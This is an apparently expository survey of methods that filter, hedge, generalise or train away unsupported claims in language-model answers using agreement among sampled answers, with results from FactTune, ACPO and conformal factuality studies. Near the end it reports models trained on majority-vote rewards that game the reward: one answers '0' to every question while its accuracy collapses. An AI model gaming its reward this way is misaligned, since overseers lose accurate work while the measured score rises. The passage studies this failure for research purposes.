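The simplest deletion algorithm scores every claim, drops those below a cut-off, and has a language model write a new text from the rest. Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, apply this idea to a pool of answers instead of a single one:

1. The model writes 50 answers, and a program splits them into sentences. (Extracting atomic claims from all 50 would cost too much.)
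2. A small model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups similar sentences.
3. The program drops every cluster with fewer sentences than a chosen minimum.
4. The original model merges the longest sentence from each remaining cluster into one answer.

Cluster size takes little compute to calculate, but it measures agreement only roughly. "She was born in 1871" and "She was born in 1868" could easily end up in one cluster because the sentences are so similar. Choosing the longest sentence in a cluster is also risky, because it may contain a detail that none of the others share.

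As in the graph-based method, merging can add facts that the first answer lacked. To separate this benefit from that of deletion, Thirukovalluru and colleagues also tested a version that only removes sentences from the first answer. These are ChatGPT's results on ASQA and on QAMPARI, a set of questions that have lists of names as answers:

| Method | Expected short answers found, ASQA | Precision, QAMPARI | Recall, QAMPARI |
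|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 37.1% | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| Deletion only | 36.2% | 24.2% | 12.5% |
| Pooling and merging | 44.1% | 23.0% | 20.5% |

Deletion made the lists more precise but less complete. Merging kept about half of the gain in precision and found many more correct names.

The ASQA result is weaker evidence that agreement helps. Answers are scored on whether the expected answers appear in the text, with no penalty for false additions, and merging randomly chosen clusters scored 42.6%. Most of the improvement on ASQA came from including more varied material, whether or not the samples agreed on it. On QAMPARI, merging random clusters cut precision to 11.9%, so agreement clearly helped. Performance levelled off after about 20 samples. The experiments used ChatGPT and Llama-2-70B, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

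### Choosing a cut-off that limits errors

A cut-off of 0.5 or 0.7 does not by itself indicate how many false claims will remain. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the cut-off using answers whose claims people have already checked. Their method, conformal factuality, is based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns scores from any model into sets with a known error rate.

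For each checked answer, the program finds the score of the highest-scoring false claim. The cut-off must be at least that high to leave the answer free of errors. Suppose nine checked answers need cut-offs of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. For $n$ checked answers and an accepted failure rate of $\alpha$, the rule is to sort these values and take number

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

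where the brackets mean rounding up. If the developer accepts a failure rate of 20%, this gives the eighth value, 0.7, and the program keeps only claims that score above it.

This works because the cut-off a new answer needs is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among the nine known values, so it has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth. In Tarvold's original biography, the highest-scoring false claim is that she trained in Copenhagen, at 0.7. The program would remove that claim and her true birthplace, which scored 0.6, but keep the claims that she was Norwegian, was a botanist and studied mosses.

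Nine checked answers can't support a target above 90%, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that at least 80% of filtered answers will contain no false claims, which is much stricter than 80% of the claims being true. But it holds only on average over the prompts and the possible sets of checked answers, so one particular set may give a cut-off that is too low. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data into halves for setting and testing the cut-off, the share of error-free answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

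It also depends on three assumptions:

- New prompts and answers must come from the same source as the checked ones, in no special order. Statisticians call this exchangeability.
- The truth labels must be right by whatever standard the developer has chosen.
- The final rewrite must neither add nor remove claims.

Nothing in the guarantee requires a useful answer, since an empty one contains no false claims.

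Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4 on 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They checked the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. They scored each claim using five further answers and broke ties with GPT-4's stated confidence. On biographies, removing around half of the claims raised the share of error-free answers from about 25% to 80%. On Natural Questions, where the share was much higher to begin with, removing about a quarter of the claims raised it by about 15 percentage points.

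Some biographies lost more than others. One shrank to "Zelma Wilson was an American architect". For a Colombian high jumper, the program kept nothing and suggested using a search engine.

#### Later refinements and failures

A guarantee that holds on average can still allow poor results on some topics. If 95% of filtered biographies are error-free for famous people but only 65% are for obscure people, an even mix of the two still meets an 80% target. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found this kind of gap for people who were probably rare in the training data. Their version of the method lets the cut-off depend on features of the prompt, so that the guarantee can hold separately for groups the developer specifies in advance.

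They also tried to keep more of the text by learning how to combine four confidence scores. At a 90% target on medical questions, the combined score kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for a score based on sample counts alone. Another option is to fix how much text to keep and let the guarantee vary. For a question about shingles vaccines, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly everything, while a 63% guarantee preserved almost the whole answer. The user would see more advice, with a warning that it has a 37% chance of containing an error.

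Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the assumptions fail. Their systems had a reference text for each question and mostly scored claims against it, so the results concern the cut-off procedure rather than agreement scores. When they set the cut-off using claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the checked data brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

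A developer would therefore need new checked answers after changing the model, and probably after a large change in what users ask. The empty answers are harder to fix because they come from scores that don't separate true claims from convincing false ones.

### Keeping the claim with a hedge

Hedging keeps a weak claim but marks it as uncertain. The program scores the claims, leaves the strong ones as they are, picks a phrase or number to express the uncertainty of each weak one, and has a language model add it to that claim alone. A later section gives a table of phrases and scores.

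For faithful hedging, the agreement score directly determines the phrase. This can make true details sound too doubtful, because samples often leave them out. To make a phrase like "about 60%" well calibrated, a developer has to adjust the scores first, using labelled claims.

A hedge keeps all the detail, so a reader who needs Tarvold's birth year at least has a year to check, but it also leaves the false year in the text. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, add that people differ in how they interpret uncertain wording, and that it's unclear how a program using the text should treat a statement marked "possibly". They prefer a vaguer claim that the model can state with confidence.

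### Replacing a claim with a vaguer one

When sampled answers disagree on a specific claim, they can still support a more general version of it. Of the ten birth years sampled for Tarvold, two match 1871, five fall in the 1870s, and all ten fall in the second half of the nineteenth century. A program can try increasingly general versions of the claim and stop at the first one that enough samples support.

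With a cut-off of 0.5, it would stop at "born in the 1870s", which is still false because she was born in 1868. Calendar decades can separate years that are close together, so "born around 1870" would have summarised the samples better.

#### Building vaguer claims from the samples

Conformal Linguistic Calibration builds its vaguer claims from the answers that the model actually gives. It was designed for short questions:

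1. The model answers the question 100 times.
2. Another model lists the distinct answers, and the program counts how often each occurs.
3. Starting with the most common answer, the program adds other answers in stages, the most similar first. For the date of Brexit, it would add 2019 to 2020 before adding 2016, even if 2016 were more common.
4. For each set, a language model writes a claim that fits the answers inside it and excludes those outside.
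5. The program uses the most specific claim whose set contains a chosen share of the 100 answers.

For example, a model unsure whether the largest US city is Los Angeles, New York or Chicago could group the first two and say "a coastal city". The share of sampled answers in that group serves as an agreement score for the vaguer claim.

The program sets the required share using labelled questions and a method called Learn-Then-Test. For each possible share, it tests statistically whether the error rate is above the chosen limit, and it accepts only the shares for which the data rule this out. The method doesn't assume that a larger set always produces a safer claim, an assumption that would be doubtful here because a language model writes each claim separately and may not make every one a true generalisation of the last.

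Jiang, Liu and Van Durme tested this on Natural Questions and on SimpleQA, a set of short questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Llama-3-8B supplied the answers and GPT-4o wrote the vaguer claims. When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, Llama wrongly said Kyiv. A vaguer answer, a city in central or eastern Ukraine, was also wrong. The still vaguer "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was right.

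Accuracy rose steadily on both datasets as the claims became vaguer, and it stayed within the guarantee. On SimpleQA, the small model could exceed GPT-4o's 38.2% accuracy, but only by giving less specific answers. Declining to answer the least certain questions helped much less on SimpleQA and gave unstable results when the model declined most of them.

GPT-4o sometimes ignored sampled answers that it could identify as false, just as a claim extractor may correct errors in the text it is splitting. The researchers reduced this by telling it to describe the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes. For 53 of the vaguer claims, a person marked which sampled answers fitted each one. Measured against the answers each claim was meant to cover, these marks had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.91, so the claims often covered slightly more or less than they should have.

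#### Making whole biographies less specific

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes Selective Abstraction, which generalises or deletes weak claims in a long answer. The model splits its answer into claims and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 100. For each claim below the cut-off, it writes a sequence of increasingly general versions, such as "born in Warsaw", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe", and rates those too. The program picks the most specific version above the cut-off, or deletes the claim if none qualifies. The model then writes a new text from the selected claims.

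This uses the model's stated confidence, not agreement between samples. Goren and colleagues show how generalising compares with deletion, but not how well it works with agreement scores, because they excluded sampling methods from their comparison of confidence scores.

They compared the two at many cut-offs, plotting the share of unsupported claims against the share of the original information that remained. The table gives the area under this curve, multiplied by 100. Lower values are better.

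| Model | Biographies, deleting | Biographies, generalising | LongFact, deleting | LongFact, generalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Generalising was better in all ten settings, by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. On biographies, the advantage was about the same when the scores came from gpt-oss-120b's token probabilities, so it probably doesn't depend on stated confidence.

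Selective Abstraction improved on the results of having the model revise each weak claim once by only 7% to 8% on average. Most of the benefit seems to come from allowing vaguer claims at all, and less from the sequence of versions.

A simpler method that does use samples has a model combine five answers into one that is consistent with all of them. At the same level of retained information, its error rate was on average 16 percentage points higher than Selective Abstraction's on biographies and 26 points higher on LongFact. It merges whole answers without scoring individual claims, so this comparison doesn't test claim-level agreement.

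High cut-offs can make the text nearly useless. In gpt-oss-20b's biography of the film director George Cukor, 70% of the claims were unsupported. A cut-off of 75 reduced this to 38% and kept 68% of the information. A cut-off of 98 reduced it to 17% but kept only 18% of the information, and the biography included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

Whether readers would want the edited answer depends on how accurate the original was. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 100 pairs of original and edited answers without being told which was which. It chose the edited answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. For answers by GPT-5.2, the most accurate of the models, it chose the original in 12 of 20 pairs and the edited answer in 3. Many of those originals were about as accurate as the edited answers and contained more detail.

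Goren and colleagues also describe a way to set the cut-off for a target error rate. Their guarantee applies to the share of claims that are wrong, while Mohri and Hashimoto's applies to the share of answers with any error. In Goren and colleagues' tests, the average error rate came close to the target. But the proof treats the claims as exchangeable, and claims from the same biography tend to be wrong together. A thousand claims from 20 biographies therefore provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

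### How rewriting goes wrong

The final text can still be flawed when the right claims are chosen. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, a biography of the para-athlete Sharad Kumar originally said he had polio. The program deleted that claim, but the new version says he pursued sport "despite his condition" without saying what the condition was.

Deletion can also leave a fragment for which the rewriting model adds an unsupported explanation. One of Goren and colleagues' examples falsely states that the American footballer Darrius Heyward-Bey won the Biletnikoff Award, a prize for college receivers. At a high cut-off, the program dropped the claim that he won the award but kept the description of it. The rewritten text says the award "highlights the level of competition he faced", which suggests a connection between him and the award that none of the remaining claims supports.

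Proofs have a similar problem, because a step may be true but useless without the step before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that Mohri and Hashimoto's original method scores each claim independently.

A rewriting model can restore a deleted claim, because it is often the same model that made the mistake and it may see the original request again. It is most likely to restore the false claims that it repeats most often. For example, if it is given three safe facts about Tarvold and asked for a biography, it could add that she trained in Copenhagen, as it did in seven of the ten samples.

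Some instructions make this easier. Mohri and Hashimoto tell the model to use only the facts provided, but the merging prompt in Atomic Self-Consistency includes the instruction to "add any missing details". The sample answer in that prompt contains a character's name and a reference to the Second World War that appear in none of the sentences to be merged.

With careful instructions, losses are fairly rare. Goren and colleagues used language models to check 500 rewritten answers and found that 95.6% of the selected claims were fully preserved, 2.0% had lost some detail, 2.1% were missing and 0.2% were distorted. A separate manual check of ten biographies with 619 claims found only four that editing had made hard to understand, because something they depended on had changed. But the first check did not cover whether the rewritten answers contained anything new.

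To catch additions, a program can extract the claims from the final text and have an entailment model compare them with the approved list. If the list doesn't support a claim, the program can rewrite the text again or show the list instead.

### What one answer costs

These methods turn one request into many model calls. The table gives the approximate number for one answer, without a final check for additions:

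| Method | Calls | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal factuality, 5 samples | 13 | 1 answer, 1 split, 5 samples, 5 comparisons, 1 rewrite |
| Atomic Self-Consistency | 51 | 50 answers, 1 merge |
| Selective Abstraction, 50 claims, half of them weak | 54 | 4 for the whole answer, 2 for each weak claim |
| Conformal Linguistic Calibration, 30 claims | over 3,000 | 100 short answers per claim, plus grouping and rewriting |

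The calls vary in size, and many can run at the same time. Selective Abstraction still raised the average time per biography on one graphics processor from 109 to 281 seconds for gpt-oss-120b, and from 8.5 to 80 seconds for gpt-oss-20b. Asking gpt-oss-120b to reason for longer took 231 seconds but reduced its error rate by less than 2 percentage points, compared with 17 points for Selective Abstraction at a cut-off of 80.

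Small entailment models can make the comparisons with much less computation. Chen and colleagues found that one with 184 million parameters matched or beat language models at scoring claims against a reference text. Their estimates imply that it uses about 29 times less computation per token than gpt-oss-20b and 67 times less than Qwen3-8B. They put the saving for the whole scoring process at over 100 times. Generating the samples still takes the same amount of computation.

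Jiang, Liu and Van Durme avoided sampling for each new claim by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B to rewrite claims at a requested level of confidence. They used their pipeline to create the 3,770 training examples, which is the only step that requires sampling. On biographies, requests for greater confidence produced vaguer claims and higher factual precision, while the same model without this training didn't follow such requests consistently.

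## Training a model to leave out claims its samples do not support

Filtering an answer by agreement can take dozens of extra model calls for each question. A developer can instead do most of this computation once, by scoring a large set of sampled answers and training the model to write more like the high-scoring ones. The trained model then answers in a single pass, ideally without the claims that a filter would have removed.

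### From claim scores to preference pairs

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each training prompt.
2. Give every claim in every response an agreement score.
3. Average or add the claim scores to get one score per response.
4. Pair up responses to the same prompt, mark the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred, and train with DPO.

Suppose the model writes four biographies of Sunniva Tarvold. All four call her Norwegian and a botanist, which score 1.0 each, and they differ in the rest:

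| Biography | Other claims, with agreement scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A | studied mosses (0.9) | 0.97 |
| B | studied mosses (0.9), trained in Copenhagen (0.7) | 0.90 |
| C | born in Bergen (0.6), born in 1871 (0.2) | 0.70 |
| D | born in 1868 (0.2), trained in Uppsala (0.1) | 0.58 |

These make six pairs. A wins all three of its pairs, B wins two and loses one, C wins one and loses two, and D loses all three. At the start of training, DPO pushes the winner up and the loser down with the same force in every pair, so the net push on each biography is its wins minus its losses: +3, +1, −1 and −3. Adding up the pushes on the biographies that contain a claim gives a rough idea of what training does to that claim:

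| Claim | True? | Agreement score | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied mosses | yes | 0.9 | +4 |
| Trained in Copenhagen | no | 0.7 | +1 |
| Born in Bergen | yes | 0.6 | −1 |
| Born in 1871 | no | 0.2 | −1 |
| Born in 1868 | yes | 0.2 | −3 |
| Trained in Uppsala | yes | 0.1 | −3 |

Training makes Copenhagen more likely and Uppsala less likely because the model repeats its mistake in most samples. Better training can't fix that, since the scores are misleading. A second problem comes from labelling whole responses. Bergen has a much higher score than 1871, but training treats them the same because both claims appear in biography C.

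DPO uses only the prompt, the two texts and the label. It doesn't see the claim scores or how far apart the two responses scored, so A's narrow win over B counts as much as its clear win over D. With thousands of pairs, accidents like the one in biography C should partly cancel out, leaving the features that tend to separate high-scoring from low-scoring responses across many prompts, such as exact birth years for little-known people.

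### FactTune

Tian and colleagues tested this approach in 2023 with FactTune. FactTune-MC (for "model confidence"), the version without a reference text, uses a form of question resampling. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims from a response and turns each into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama-1-7B answers each question 20 times, and a program groups the matching answers. A claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, and the response's score is the average over its claims.

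This score does not depend on which answer the claim gives. If 14 of 20 answers to "Where did Tarvold train?" are Copenhagen, the claim in the biography scores 0.7 whether it gives Copenhagen or Uppsala. FactTune-MC therefore rewards a model for writing about subjects on which its sampled answers agree. This is well suited to teaching a model what to leave out, but it can't teach the model to correct an occasional wrong answer to a question it usually gets right.

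The biography data covered 296 people with ten responses each. Pairing each person's responses in every possible way gives 45 pairs per person, or 13,320 in total before removing ties. The medical data had six questions about each of 150 conditions and six answers per question, for up to 13,500 pairs. A second version, FactTune-FS, replaces the agreement scores with FActScore's automatic check against Wikipedia.

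The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer for 59 other people and 50 other conditions. The starting point is a model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same task.

| Model and task | Before FactTune | FactTune-MC | FactTune-FS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.78 / 12.16 | 10.59 / 2.94 | 14.81 / 3.75 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.19 / 5.19 | 11.31 / 2.06 | 17.06 / 2.00 |
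| Llama-1, medical | 10.75 / 6.31 | 12.31 / 6.88 | 10.88 / 4.50 |
| Llama-2, medical | 11.75 / 6.75 | 11.41 / 4.80 | 12.53 / 3.47 |

On Llama-2's biographies, FactTune-MC removed more than three incorrect claims per answer and cost less than one correct claim. Factual precision rose from 70.1% to 84.6%. (Llama-1 supplied the resampled answers in every experiment, so this result shows one model learning from another's agreement.)

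The medical results are weaker. After training, Llama-1 made more incorrect claims, 6.88 instead of 6.31. Its precision rose only slightly, from 63.0% to 64.2%, because it also made more correct claims. One possible reason is that many medical questions have several right answers. For example, a model may give a different correct symptom of a stroke in each sample, so the largest group of matching answers will be small.

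FactTune-FS had higher precision than FactTune-MC in all four settings. It also made more correct claims than the starting model in all four, while FactTune-MC made fewer than the starting model in three. The agreement score used in FactTune-MC usually counts against a true claim that the model rarely makes, but the fact-checker used in FactTune-FS can reward it.

Tian and colleagues also applied both versions to Llama-2-Chat, which had already been trained on human preferences. With FactTune-MC, correct claims in its biographies rose from 19.03 to 20.91 and incorrect ones fell from 6.41 to 4.84. On medical questions, incorrect claims again rose slightly, from 5.50 to 5.69.

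FActScore graded all these answers, which could favour FactTune-FS, the version trained on FActScore. Human raters therefore checked FactTune-FS on Llama-1 and also found that accuracy rose, from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical answers. They didn't check FactTune-MC, but its training never used FActScore, so it had less opportunity to exploit FActScore's mistakes.

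#### What the ablations found

An ablation changes one part of a method to see how much that part matters. These runs used 12 resampled answers per claim and the share in the largest group:

| Source of the claims | Matching of answers | Biographies: correct / incorrect (precision) | Medical: correct / incorrect (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities or noun phrases | Shared words | 12.7 / 6.31 (69.3%) | 9.5 / 4.78 (67.3%) |
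| Written claims | Shared words | 12.2 / 2.56 (84.0%) | 10.2 / 5.19 (67.3%) |
| Written claims | GPT-3.5 | 13.7 / 4.16 (79.4%) | 11.7 / 6.00 (66.8%) |

Written claims worked far better than entities for biographies but no better for medical answers. Using entities avoids GPT-3.5 and its cost.

Surprisingly, matching answers with a crude program produced better training data than matching them with GPT-3.5. The program treats two answers as equal if they contain the same words, ignoring words like "the". Tian and colleagues suspect that it always errs in the same direction, while GPT-3.5 errs in both. A preference pair depends only on which response scores higher, so an error that shifts every score the same way does little harm, but random errors can reverse the order.

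Replacing the largest group's share with entropy, again using written claims and shared words, lowered precision on biographies to 81.0% but raised it on medical answers to 71.1%. Combining FactTune-FS with DoLa, which compares the predictions of a model's earlier and later layers as it writes, raised precision in three of four settings.

Training also made the answers' sentences simpler and more direct, and some biographies no longer told events in order. GPT-4 rated FactTune-FS's answers as less conversational than the starting model's in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2. These style changes were unintended, but a label on a whole response rewards everything about it, including its tone.

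### ACPO

FactTune-MC needs GPT-3.5 to write every claim and question. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, removed that dependence. Their method, ACPO, works on raw sentences:

1. The model writes 30 responses to each of 2,097 training prompts from LongFact.
2. A program splits the responses into sentences and treats each sentence as one claim.
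3. The program clusters similar sentences from all 30 responses, as in Atomic Self-Consistency.
4. A sentence adds 1 to its response's score if its cluster has at least two sentences, and subtracts 1 if it is alone.
5. The response with the highest total becomes the preferred one, and the response with the lowest total becomes the other half of the pair.

ACPO's threshold of two sentences out of 30 responses is very low, equivalent to a support rate below 0.07, so it mainly penalises statements that the model makes only once. It also clusters sentences by similarity, so two sentences with different birth years can count as agreeing.

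Adding scores instead of averaging them strongly favors longer responses. Suppose one response has eight shared sentences and four unshared ones, while another has three sentences, all shared. Their totals are 4 and 3, so ACPO prefers the longer response even though a smaller proportion of its sentences is supported. The penalty limits this effect. Without it, Phi-3's biographies contained 99.7 claims instead of 67.1, and precision fell from 51.8% to 46.9%.

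Chen and colleagues compared ACPO with the untrained model and FactAlign, a 2024 method that learns from an automatic fact-checker's labels. Each cell gives factual precision, with the average number of claims in brackets:

| Model and test | Untrained | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 79.8% (121.2) | 83.3% (119.9) | 82.1% (143.8) |
| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 55.9% (61.0) | 57.1% (56.7) | 58.0% (68.0) |
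| Phi-3-mini, LongFact | 78.0% (90.2) | 81.2% (113.8) | 84.6% (70.7) |
| Phi-3-mini, biographies | 41.7% (88.4) | 47.1% (100.9) | 51.8% (67.1) |

ACPO had higher precision than FactAlign in three of the four settings, while FactAlign had higher precision with Llama-3 on LongFact. ACPO's average lead was 1.95 percentage points. But the ACPO models generated their answers at temperature 0, and the others at 0.5 or 0.6. With every model at temperature 0, the average lead fell to 1.2 points. On a separate F1 measure for LongFact, which also rewards recall, Llama-3 scored 83.8 with ACPO and 80.3 with FactAlign.

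Multiplying the claim counts by the error rates shows that the two models improved in different ways. Phi-3 went from about 52 false claims per biography to 32 and lost a small number of true ones. Llama-3 went from about 27 false claims to 29, but its precision rose because it added true claims faster than false ones. It therefore didn't learn to leave out false claims in any useful sense. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference in length to how consistent each model is. Most of Phi-3's sentences had no match in other samples, so its longer responses tended to receive more penalties.

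Beating FactAlign may not be a demanding test. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with FactAlign and four other factuality methods and graded them all the same way. FactAlign's precision on biographies was 34.3%, compared with 35.1% for the model without factuality training, and no method brought a substantial improvement. They used smaller training budgets than the original studies and didn't test FactTune-MC or ACPO. Still, these results are a good reason to wait for an independent test before relying on gains of a few points.

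ACPO's clearest advantage is speed. Once the 30 responses exist, scoring them takes 3.3 seconds per prompt, compared with 1,376 seconds if GPT-4 extracts and verifies the claims. Scoring the whole training set one prompt at a time takes about two hours instead of 33 days. Training then took 1 hour for Phi-3 and 2.5 hours for Llama-3 on four H800 processors.

### When agreement rises and truth doesn't

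A second round of training on agreement might help more than one. Chen and colleagues tried this with Phi-3, starting from the model they had already trained. They measured the sentence total described above and factual precision on biographies. "Best of several" means sampling several answers and choosing the one with the highest total.

| Model | Answer | Agreement total | Factual precision | Claims |
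|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Single | −5.61 | 42.9% | 85.3 |
| Untrained | Best of several | 4.10 | 45.7% | 84.5 |
| After round 1 | Single | 1.27 | 51.8% | 67.1 |
| After round 1 | Best of several | 7.97 | 54.0% | 70.7 |
| After round 2 | Single | 2.30 | 48.2% | 80.5 |
| After round 2 | Best of several | 10.83 | 51.8% | 93.4 |

After the first round of training, a single answer from the model was more precise than the best of several from the untrained model, and it needed no extra samples. Lowering the untrained model's temperature didn't have the same effect, since its precision never rose above 43.2%.

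In the second round, the agreement total rose again, from 1.27 to 2.30, but precision fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. The biographies also grew longer, gaining about four true claims and nine false ones by the same rough calculation as before. A higher total doesn't reliably mean a more accurate answer when the answers come from different models. The untrained model's best-of-several answers had a higher total than the trained model's single answers after round 1, but their precision was six points lower.

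Chen and colleagues think the likely cause is overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. This is plausible because ACPO has only one pair per prompt, the first round went through the data 25 times, and the training prompts came from LongFact while the test was on biographies. A second round with new prompts or fewer passes would help test this explanation.

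#### How training strengthens the majority answer

There is another possible explanation, which would apply even with unlimited data. Training on agreement changes the samples from which the agreement is measured. Take a single question, where did Tarvold train, and reward the majority answer with 1 and every other answer with 0. The solution that maximises the reinforcement learning objective from the first section is

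$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round multiplies the majority answer's probability by $e \approx 2.72$ and then rescales all the answers to add up to 1. If each round starts from the model that the last one produced, the probabilities change like this:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen (false, majority) | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
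| Uppsala (true) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Agreement rises towards 1 while accuracy falls towards 0. If Uppsala had been the majority answer, the same arithmetic would have raised accuracy from 70% to 98%. The reward does not indicate which case applies. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is true.

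In a biography, the model can also raise agreement between its samples by leaving out rare claims, which is the intended effect. In ACPO's first round, the scores came from the untrained model's samples and stayed fixed during training. The second round used samples from a model already trained to agree with itself, so sentences shared between those samples were probably weaker evidence of truth.

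Experiments on reasoning problems show a more severe form of the same failure. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model trained on its own majority votes improved at first, but then its reward suddenly jumped while its accuracy on new problems collapsed. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to answer "0" to every science question, even when its reasoning contained the correct answer. It earned the full reward because all its samples agreed. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder case. Training on majority votes raised agreement much faster than training on true labels did, and accuracy stopped improving soon after agreement reached its limit.

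Majority votes can still teach a model something new. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examined unseen problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong. After training on majority votes, the majority answer became correct about three times as often as resampling alone would explain. The paper suggests that wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions that largely cancel out, while correct labels push it in a common direction. Training on true labels gave even better results.

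Factual recall probably benefits less from this effect. Learning to solve one equation helps a model solve others, but learning where Tarvold trained doesn't help it recall where another botanist trained. A habit can still carry over, such as leaving out exact dates for obscure people. One round of training may teach most of that habit, and further rounds may then mainly strengthen majority answers.

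*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more consistent, recommends combining that goal with a loss based on true labels or outside rewards. A simpler precaution is to decide when to stop training by measuring factual precision on a set of checked answers, since the agreement score will keep rising whether or not precision improves.

Agreement between samples may also be less useful for models that have already had other training. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), models with standard post-training repeated the same invented name in 68.4% of their confident errors. A developer may therefore get better scores by sampling from the base model.

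### Letting the model judge its own claims

*Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) replaces agreement between samples with the model's own judgement of each claim. GPT-3.5 again extracts the claims and writes a question for each. The model then receives the question with the claim as a proposed answer, and chooses between "A. True" and "B. False". The probability it gives to "True" is the claim's score. Responses are ranked by their average claim score, and DPO training follows as before.

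This score depends on the claim itself, unlike FactTune-MC's, so Uppsala and Copenhagen can get different scores. It also needs only one short judgement per claim instead of 20 answers. But the models tested were overconfident, so Zhang and colleagues first trained the judge, using about 50,000 prompts from Wikipedia and 32,500 multiple-choice questions. The model sampled answers to each prompt, and an entailment model labelled them true or false by comparing them with the known correct answer.

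They tested both versions on biographies, along with their own rerun of FactTune-MC. Each cell gives correct and incorrect claims, with FActScore in brackets:

| Training | Llama-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.70 / 16.92 (30.7%) | 8.84 / 12.65 (40.5%) |
| FactTune-MC | 10.98 / 21.33 (30.9%) | 12.64 / 16.16 (42.7%) |
| Self-judgement | 6.21 / 13.19 (31.3%) | 8.46 / 11.17 (42.7%) |
| Self-judgement with a trained judge | 8.54 / 13.49 (38.3%) | 12.12 / 14.44 (46.5%) |

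Nearly all of self-judgement's advantage over agreement came from training the judge on known answers. The complete method therefore needs outside labels, though not for the biographies.

The rerun of FactTune-MC also shows that these results are fragile. In the original study, incorrect claims fell steeply on biographies, but in the rerun they rose for both models and precision barely changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because they used too few training prompts.

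They also tried agreement on short questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. For Llama-2, preferring the largest group of equivalent answers lowered the share of true answers from 50.4% to 44.4%, though the answers became more informative. The majority answer is likely to be wrong on questions about common misconceptions. The trained judge raised the share to 55.1%.

Training a model only on its own judgement of its output can make it say far less. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included this reward as a baseline for Qwen2.5-14B. Precision on LongFact rose from 68.5% to 71.8%, but recall, measured against a target of 64 supported claims, fell from 61.4% to 23.2%.

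### Agreement as a reward for long text

Reinforcement learning seems a natural fit for agreement scores. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm, already samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The same samples could supply the agreement scores without extra sampling. But the samples behind the scores would then change as the model trains, which creates the conditions for the failures described above.

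Much of the recent work on agreement rewards uses problems with a short final answer. One exception is *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), which asks a model the same question in different words and rewards similarly worded answers. For long answers, the reward used no truth labels. A model trained on one dataset and tested on another gave more consistent answers, which is useful if users complain about getting a different answer each time, but its accuracy changed little.

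FAITH, a 2026 method, uses agreement indirectly. It samples several answers to each training question, estimates from their consistency whether the model knows the answer, and bases the reward on that estimate. Amatya and colleagues reproduced most of its training steps and then asked the model for biographies. The trained model answered each request with one very short sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the model before this training. They attribute this to the training data, which consisted of short questions with answers of a few words.

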